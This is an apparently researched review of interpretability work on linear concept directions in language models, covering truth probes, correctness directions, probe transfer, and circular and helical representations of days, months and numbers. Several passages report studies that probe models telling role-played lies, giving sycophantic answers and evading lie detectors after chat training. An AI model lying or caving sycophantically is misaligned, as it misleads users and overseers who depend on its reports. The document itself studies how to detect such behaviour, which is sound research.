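In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trained a truth direction by giving LLaMA-3-8B one statement at a time, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India." or "The giant anteater is a fish." They used the activation at the full stop in layer 12, where the activations for true and false statements differed most relative to the spread within each group. In Gemma-7B, this was layer 16.

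In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a truth classifier only on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then inserted "not" into the statements and found that the classifier failed. They concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth only in the training data. *The Geometry of Truth* showed that training on both affirmative and negated statements helps, but did not explain why.

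Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with two directions. They approximate each activation as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

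Suppose μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). The difference in means for affirmative statements then points along (1, 2). If we average over both kinds of statement, t_P cancels and the difference points along (1, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bhopal is in India" (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| "Bhopal is in Peru" (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
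| "Bhopal is not in Peru" (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| "Bhopal is not in India" (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The direction (1, 2) classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If t_P were shorter, it could classify the negated ones correctly too, so the size of the failure depends on the lengths of the two vectors.

In LLaMA-3-8B, t_G classified affirmative and negated statements well on topics left out of the training data, while t_P got almost all the negated ones wrong. Adding statements with "and" and "or" revealed no third direction of similar importance. Gemma-7B had the same two directions, but t_G alone classified statements less well than the two could have together.

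These tests subtracted each topic's average from its activations, but a detector can't compute that average from a single new statement. Bürger's team therefore built a detector that combines t_G with a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. The table compares its accuracy on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with that of a logistic probe and of contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks for a truth direction without labels by requiring consistent scores for a statement and its negation.

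| Test | Detector with t_G | Logistic probe | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| The model's own lies and honest replies | 95% | 79% | 73% |

For the last row, the model played roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. It produced 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies. Nearly all the lies came from scenarios with a reason to lie, so a detector could have been recognising the scenario rather than the lie. The new detector correctly classified honest replies in such scenarios 90% of the time on average, but there were only six such replies.

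After the team projected out t_G and t_P, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. Individual topics therefore have other features that correlate with truth, and a probe trained on one topic may rely on them.

### Is the model's own answer correct?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly, rather than whether a statement someone else wrote was true. They used seven sets of questions on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were similar.

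The probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge sets, had the highest similarity, above 0.7, and transferred well between the two.

A probe trained on six of the seven tasks didn't work well on the seventh. No weighted sum of the six tasks' separate probes matched the seventh task's own probe either, even with weights fitted to the seventh task. However, a single probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than the separate probes. One direction can therefore serve all seven tasks, but researchers can't find it without examples from each.

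In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers. They computed a direction from each of three sets of questions: science (ARC-Challenge), school biology (MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In Llama-3.1-8B, no two of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.10. In Gemma-2-2B, the science direction had a similarity of 0.25 with the biology direction and 0.30 with the misconceptions direction.

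In Gemma-2-2B, choosing answers with the science direction was 22.4 points more accurate on history questions than choosing the most probable answer. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a text, it was 16.7 points less accurate. Answers in both benchmarks are labeled "correct", but a plausible continuation need not be true, so the failure on HellaSwag is not surprising.

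### Directions from general to specific

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specific truth directions. They collected true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, and descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a logistic probe at layer 33 trained on any one of these five types worked well on the other four. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

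One kind of lying was sycophantic. The model first answered a science question on its own, then again after a supposed expert suggested an answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie.

For the other kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying's team labelled true statements as lies because they go against what the user expects. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would therefore have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset, so a low AUROC doesn't necessarily mean the probe is faulty.

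A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction that the narrower probes had missed, but a joint probe can also succeed by combining separate directions. Suppose truth changes only the first coordinate for scientific statements and only the second for legal ones, from −1 to +1 for both. The direction (1, 1) then separates true from false in both domains, although truth has a different direction in each. The joint probe also had to classify true statements as lies in one dataset, so it can't be measuring literal truth alone.

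The steering results support the same conclusion. Ying's team measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's on 1,024 factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. However, both effects are small, so neither kind of direction changes the model's answers much.

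Their study also shows why a low cosine similarity between two probes is weak evidence that they measure different things. They compare the probes w_A and w_B with

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. Take w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), with variances of 1 and 0.01 along the two uncorrelated coordinates. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, but the scores have a correlation of 0.83, because the coordinate on which the probes disagree hardly varies.

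This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The fit is close partly because, if w_B classifies the test texts almost perfectly, its scores are nearly a copy of the labels, so any probe whose scores correlate with them must also classify well. Low ordinary cosines, like those that Azizian's and Armstrong's teams report, can therefore exaggerate the difference between tasks, and the failures to transfer are better evidence of that difference.

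### Do models know more than they say?

Armstrong and colleagues argued in *Correctness Is a Direction* that when a probe finds the right answer but the model's output is wrong, the model contains information about the answer that its output doesn't reflect. They computed a correctness direction from 50 labelled questions, then scored each answer option by the dot product of its activation with that direction. For comparison, they chose the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token.

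| Model and benchmark | Highest probability | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 44.4% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science questions | 46% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, common misconceptions | 28.7% | 80.4% |

The October 2026 version of the paper is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests the opposite conclusion. The earlier figures already gave reasons for doubt. The baseline uses the probability of an answer's text, which depends on how common the wording is, so it can understate how well the model would do if asked to choose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 83.4% for Llama-3.1-8B on the same science benchmark, far above the correctness direction's score.

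The large gain on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, required a direction computed from TruthfulQA itself. With the direction from science questions, the gain was only 12.9 points in Gemma-2-2B and 8.6 in Llama-3.2-1B. The TruthfulQA direction may therefore reflect how correct answers in that benchmark tend to be worded, such as more cautiously. When Armstrong's team used the science direction to choose among five answers generated by a model, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Perfect selection would have given 46.7%.

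Other studies measure how much the activations add to what is visible from outside, and most find little:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds activations to an error detector that already uses the model's output. In a Llama model, this raised the AUROC by 0.060 on multiple-choice questions but by only 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base. The gains for a Qwen model were 0.029 and 0.002.
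- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about 3 points or less over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.
- *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on the activations when the model wrote its own answers.

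*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* offers a good explanation for the weak results. A model's own computation produces its refusals, so its activations must contain the decision to refuse. An answer's correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent that correctness.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also reports an exception, a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge a claim about its final position. The claim alone gives no clue to whether it is true. For short paths, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference between the answers. For paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. So the model computed something about the short paths that its output didn't fully reflect.

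*Revealing economic facts* (2025) finds a larger advantage for activations. A linear model trained on them with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text did, especially for less common statistics. But the labels also teach the linear model how a place's features relate to the statistic. If the activations encode that a region is urban and industrial, the linear model can estimate its income even if the language model never learned the figure.

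### A direction can reverse within a conversation

All these probes rely on the assumption that a direction has a fixed meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model yes/no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. They then trained a regularised logistic regression on these activations to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

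To measure how well the direction separates the answers, they used

margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

The sum is over the questions. A question adds 3 if the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, and subtracts 3 if the scores are swapped.

Lampinen and colleagues first tested the direction by telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it a few deliberately wrong answers. The margin became negative. The direction might have tracked which answer was appropriate rather than which was factual, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data and computed a new direction that worked in both settings.

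They then inserted prewritten conversations before the questions. In one, an AI model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but changed from positive to negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. This reversal appeared in all the later layers where the probe reliably detected factuality.

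Gemma's own answers changed as well. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness and from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts. Checking the probe on general facts during the conversation would therefore have revealed little wrong.

Several variations suggest that the role matters more than the topic:

- In a scripted argument between two AI models about whether they are conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed.
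- Science-fiction stories with similar content had a much weaker effect.
- When an extra exchange made the model criticise its earlier claims about chakras, the margin partly recovered.

The reversal was somewhat weaker in Gemma 3 12B, and there was little change in the 4B model. These differences may reflect how well each model follows a long conversation rather than size itself.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. The factual answer is open to dispute in the conversation about AI consciousness, though less so in the one about chakras. The results also don't show that Gemma lost the factual information, because the direction could be tracking what the current speaker would assert, which would give the same pattern. The opposite-day examples rule out only one simple version of this explanation.

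The effect of steering can reverse too. Lampinen's team steered the model with a direction at the token before the answer that normally pushes it towards "Yes". The direction pushed the model towards "No" after the chakra conversation, but still pushed it towards "Yes" after the consciousness conversation.

### Further training changes directions too

After chat training, the Llama models represented sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B base models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. A probe that works on a base model therefore needs testing again after chat training.

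Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared directions before and after reinforcement learning, though only in Qwen3-0.6B. The concept was reasoning versus recall, represented by 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. The model used for the "after" comparison was a public version that someone else had trained on mathematics with GRPO, which rewards a model's better answers relative to its other answers to the same problem.

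Probes fitted separately to the two versions both had an AUROC of 1.00, so the distinction was readable in each. But the direction changed between versions, with the difference in means having an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees.

Even so, the old direction may still work, since two directions can be far apart and give similar scores, as the example with w_A and w_B showed. Applying the old direction to the new model's activations would be a more useful test. The concept can also be detected without a language model: a classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.99. The directions may therefore separate mathematical from trivia vocabulary, so the study provides little evidence about whether a direction for reasoning itself persists through training.

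### Between languages

A concept direction found in English can work in French only if the concept changes the activations similarly in both languages. It also helps if changing the language doesn't shift the score by itself. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the second point in *When Language Representations Interact*. They computed directions for the 28 contrasts between eight Germanic and Romance languages in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, using the unembedding vectors of translated word pairs and the causal inner product described earlier.

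Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. In Qwen3-4B, the model the paper discusses in most detail, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French texts from Spanish ones. The direction from male to female did not separate them, which is desirable for a gender probe used in several languages.

However, this doesn't test the first condition. A gender probe could give French and Spanish texts the same average score and still fail to distinguish "roi" from "reine". Acharya and colleagues compared concept directions across languages more directly, but they first rotated one language's directions to match the other's, so their test doesn't show whether a direction works unchanged in another language. The direct test for truth would be to train a probe on English statements and apply it to their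 translations.

Adding the language directions to the activations changed the logits of many word pairs but had only a limited effect on the text the models generated. Even if a language direction is stable, adding it may not be enough to change the language a model writes in.

### What can a failed transfer mean?

A direction may fail on a new dataset because its label combines several concepts that the new dataset separates. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) computed directions for 32 pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly, in Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B. Three principal components accounted for more than 45% of the variance among these directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the directions had been orthogonal. Steering a word along one direction also changed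 how the model rated it on others, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. A probe for one such quality may therefore also detect related ones, and lose accuracy on texts where they no longer occur together.

Alternatively, the training data may be confounded, as they were for many of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested. One way to check is to retrain the probe with added examples that break the suspected correlation. If the probe then works on a dataset it was not trained on, the old data were probably the problem. The separate dataset is necessary because a probe trained on both the old and added examples can succeed on them by combining two unrelated directions.

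The model may also represent the same statement differently in a different context. In the Gemma 3 experiments, only the conversation before the questions and answers changed, so training the probe on a larger number of isolated statements might not have helped. Training a new probe on such conversations could show whether factuality is still linearly readable in them. If it is, comparing the new direction with the old one on general questions would show whether a single direction can work in both settings.

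## Which concepts need more than one direction?

Days of the week, months and numbers need more than one direction in LLaMA-3 models because their values form circles or combinations of circles. These circles are counterexamples to the claim that every concept is a single direction, though each still fits into a small linear subspace. Concepts such as softness and kindness have one direction each, but these directions overlap, so steering along one also affects the other.

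### Seven days on a circle

Suppose the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, 51 degrees apart, starting with Monday at (1, 0). The last column of the table gives each day's reading along a single axis 13 degrees from the first axis.

| Day | First axis | Second axis | Tilted axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
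| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.78 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.43 |

The first axis does not distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday, or Thursday from Friday. Adding the second axis separates all three pairs. The tilted axis gives each day a different reading, but it puts Wednesday between Sunday and Saturday. Moving one day later is not a fixed step along the tilted axis, because the reading falls from Monday to Tuesday and rises from Friday to Saturday. In the plane of the first and second axes, moving one day later is always a turn of 51 degrees.

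Yes/no probes can easily fail to reveal the circle. Along the direction of Tuesday's point, Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Tuesday, and the same method works for each of the other days. A researcher who trained seven such probes would get perfect accuracy without noticing that all seven directions lie in one plane.

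### Moving a month around its circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a multidimensional shape counts as one feature rather than several. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A continuous circle allows neither split. On a unit circle, if the first coordinate is 0.62, the second has to be 0.78 or −0.78, so the coordinates depend on each other. Real activations fit the definition only to a degree, so the researchers scored how closely each candidate fit.

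They looked for candidates among the directions of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder could rebuild a circle from two directions, but both would have to be active almost all the time, so the sparsity penalty favours many directions spread around the circle. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity. They grouped similar directions and found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. In Llama 3 8B, they found circles by applying PCA to the activations at the day or month token.

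A model that represents months or days of the week as a circle can't necessarily use the circle to calculate. On prompts such as "Four months from January is", Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 correctly and GPT-2 answered 10. For days of the week, Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 correctly and GPT-2 answered 8.

To test whether Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B use the circle, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the month's two coordinates on a circle. They then moved the activation at the month token to another month's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as inserting the whole activation from a prompt with the other month. It usually worked better than swapping the five largest principal components, but that comparison favours the circle because the swap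 left the rest of the original activation in place.

The circle therefore contains enough information for the model to identify the starting month. In Mistral, the researchers also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. But these experiments don't show how the model gets from January to May. It might move four months around the circle, or use the circle only to look up the starting month.

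### Numbers on a helix

Addition of ordinary numbers offers a clue. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, approximate a model's activation for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C turns these nine values into an activation. One value grows steadily with a, and the other eight give its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle forms a helix, and the paper also calls the four-circle version a helix. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same position on the first three circles because they end in the same digit. They differ along the line and by 36 degrees on the circle that repeats every 100 numbers.

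If a model represented numbers only along a line, small errors would make its arithmetic unreliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the number activations of GPT-J, an older model, and the fit was excellent (R² = 0.997). Yet adding numbers along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. The circles can correct such errors because they represent whether a number is even and what its last digit is separately from its size.

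The team tested the helix by inserting the fitted activation for the correct first number into a prompt with a different first number. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the correct sum by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for a fit with principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

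Like GPT-J, Llama-3.1-8B has a helix for the numbers it adds, and inserting that helix works in both models. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama may use additional methods. They could not isolate the step that combines the two input helices in any model. They also note that Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits, so it needs a further mechanism to put the digits together.

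### What is six months after August?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by addition rather than by rotating around a circle of months. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

Distributed alignment search pointed to the MLP in layer 18, at the last token, as the place where the model combines the starting month and the number. Just before this MLP, swapping the starting month in a small subspace produced the answer expected for the new month more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer itself could be swapped. Yet probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22–25, after the month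 and number had been combined.

Swaps between tasks give more direct evidence. When the researchers moved the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three cyclic tasks. In the opposite direction, moving the sum from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these swaps gave the predicted number, counting answers that were 100 too high.

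This also explains some of the model's mistakes. It often gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but when swaps were made from wrongly answered questions into addition prompts, the model still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. So the error often arises when the model converts the sum back into a month.

The addition itself uses circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12. The sum 14 is at "even" on the first circle and at 4 on the other two. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on ordinary addition and used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. This worked only after they enlarged the circles tenfold, so these features alone may not fully control the answer.

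In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, write to these circles. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because it connects the circles to the parts of the network that do the calculation.

The result is compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting month at its own token in early layers. The circle identifies the month there, but the model does the addition later, at another token. A model can therefore have a representation with the same shape as a problem without using that shape to solve it.

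### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle drawn through the points for the seven days also contains many positions between them. If the model used the whole circle, a position between Monday and Tuesday might represent late Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday.

Whether a concept needs more than one direction also affects steering. In our example, moving an activation in a straight line from Monday to Thursday takes it close to the centre of the circle, far from the points for any of the days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) recommends following the curve instead and reports that distances along it match changes in the model's output.

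Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B behave more like seven separate states than a continuous circle. When they moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but shifted quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, but by then only a few layers remain to turn the activation into an output.

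They also tested two possible meanings for the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Different clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Steering equally far along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours.
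- **Uncertainty.** For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's spoke instead of moving around the circle towards the other day.

Activations from ordinary web text also left gaps between the weekdays. Activations for the same weekday varied a lot, but mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shared shift, seven clusters remained.

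The sensitivity evidence is the least certain, because some of the pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names. The result also may not carry over to continuous concepts such as colour, because days are discrete. Seven clusters in a plane still need two dimensions, but the days now look more like seven related concepts with overlapping directions than positions on a dial.

### Elements, colours and tastes

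Chemical elements are ordered by atomic number, and similar properties recur along that order. Lithium, sodium and potassium, for example, have atomic numbers 3, 11 and 19 and behave alike. A spiral can represent both the order and the recurrence, with atomic number increasing along its length and similar elements lining up from one turn to the next. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports such a spiral in three dimensions, and Lee and colleagues list LLaMA-3-70B as the model. The paper cautions that testing for a shape chosen in advance may oversimplify what the model does. As with the months, the arrangement alone doesn't show whether the model uses it to calculate.

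*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) compares activations with maps of human perception. It finds similar arrangements for colour in LLaMA-3-8B and for emotion and taste in Gemma-7B. The match is best at particular layers, so a researcher who looked at only one layer could easily miss it.

### A subspace for each hierarchy

Hierarchies take up many more dimensions than a circle, mainly because they contain many concepts. Sakata and colleagues studied hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and three other models. For each level of each hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from a member to its parent, for example from "Osaka" to "Japan". They ran each map backwards to get a direction for each parent.

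The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on branches that the researchers left out when fitting the maps. Accuracy is the share of members whose activation pointed most strongly to the right parent. An intervention counted as successful if subtracting the old parent's direction and adding the new parent's direction made the new parent more likely than the old one.

| Domain | Accuracy | Successful interventions |
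|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

The researchers kept only relations the model already knew and intervened at every layer, so success rates may be lower in other settings.

Both measures were highest when the maps used about 150–250 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. That subspace holds a whole family of concepts, so the result doesn't mean that "Japan" needs 150 directions. The location hierarchy alone has 263 country-level entries, and the method gives each parent one direction.

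Maps from one domain often identified parents in another fairly well, but interventions with them mostly failed. The directions that affect the answer therefore seem to differ between domains such as places and people, even though a probe can find information that the domains share.

The subspaces nevertheless have a similar internal structure. Sakata and colleagues compared the clusters and holes in each set of concept vectors, a method that doesn't require matching "Japan" to any particular animal. The average distance between two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary texts. But some of this difference may come from processing, because the hierarchy vectors had gone through the learned maps while the noun vectors came straight from the model.

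### When related concepts share a direction

Softness and kindness are different qualities, but people tend to associate them. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that ratings of words for dozens of such qualities mostly reduce to three dimensions: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. Two studies compared concept directions in language models with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words.

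Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, computed directions for 28 scales from the embedding tables of Gemma 3 models. Each direction was the average difference between the words in ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". Words' positions along a direction correlated with people's survey ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. In Gemma-3-12B, the cosine similarity of two directions also correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings on the two scales.

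Kozlowski and Boutyline later found the same pattern in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, so the angles are not just a property of the embedding table. They are also unlikely to be accidental, even though training alone doesn't determine them.

When two concept directions overlap, steering along one also changes the reading for the other. If the directions for soft and kind have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing an activation 10 units towards soft raises its reading for kind by 3. This follows from geometry alone, so both studies also checked the model's answers. They changed only the vectors of the word under discussion, such as "winter", and asked the model to choose between two opposites on another scale. Steering "winter" towards beautiful could also make the model more likely to call it kind. In Gemma-3-1B, these side effects reached about 10 percentage points for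 the most similar directions. They were smaller in larger models, but in Llama-3.1-70B the intended effects were smaller too, so the smaller side effects don't show that its concepts are more independent.

We can avoid the geometric side effect by using soft − 0.3·kind as the steering direction. Steering along it leaves the reading for kind unchanged, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original soft direction. But if the model's concept of softness includes an association with kindness, the new direction represents a narrower concept.

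Park and colleagues use whitening to put separable concepts at right angles, which raises the same problem on a larger scale. The method assumes that these concepts are almost independent across the vocabulary, but the survey suggests that many evaluative concepts are not. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%.

Coordinates that put concept directions at right angles help with changing one concept while leaving the others alone, but the original angles are more useful for finding out which concepts the model associates with one another. A probe for kindness that also responds to softness may be correctly detecting one of those associations.

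### What remains of the linear representation hypothesis?

The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a model uses is a single direction, is false for Llama-3.1-8B. The circles for numbers are the clearest counterexample, because interventions on them change the model's answers and particular neurons write to them. The circles for days and months are also evidence against it. However, a concept can occupy a plane without being a counterexample. Truth in affirmative and negated statements involves two directions, but one of them is enough to tell true from false.

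Neither coordinate of the period-10 circle identifies the last digit on its own, and changing one without the other moves the activation off the circle. This is a reason to treat the circle as one two-dimensional feature rather than two one-dimensional features, but the answer depends partly on what counts as one feature. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is statistical and doesn't refer to how the model uses the feature.

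They also defend the broader idea. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. The activation can still be a sum of contributions from separate features, as the original hypothesis assumes, if some features contribute a point in a plane instead of a multiple of one vector. The probe that finds the circle is an ordinary linear regression with two outputs. Lee and colleagues' definition of linear decodability also allows several outputs, so by that standard a circle is linearly represented.

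This defence is informative only if the subspace is small, since any shape fits into the full 4,096 dimensions. It is informative for the circle, which needs two dimensions, and the helix, which needs at most nine. The defence would fail for a concept that depends on an activation's distance from a centre rather than its direction. Lee and colleagues cite an example of such concentric representations, but it comes from a recurrent network, not a transformer.

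These exceptions don't affect the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, but they don't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them.
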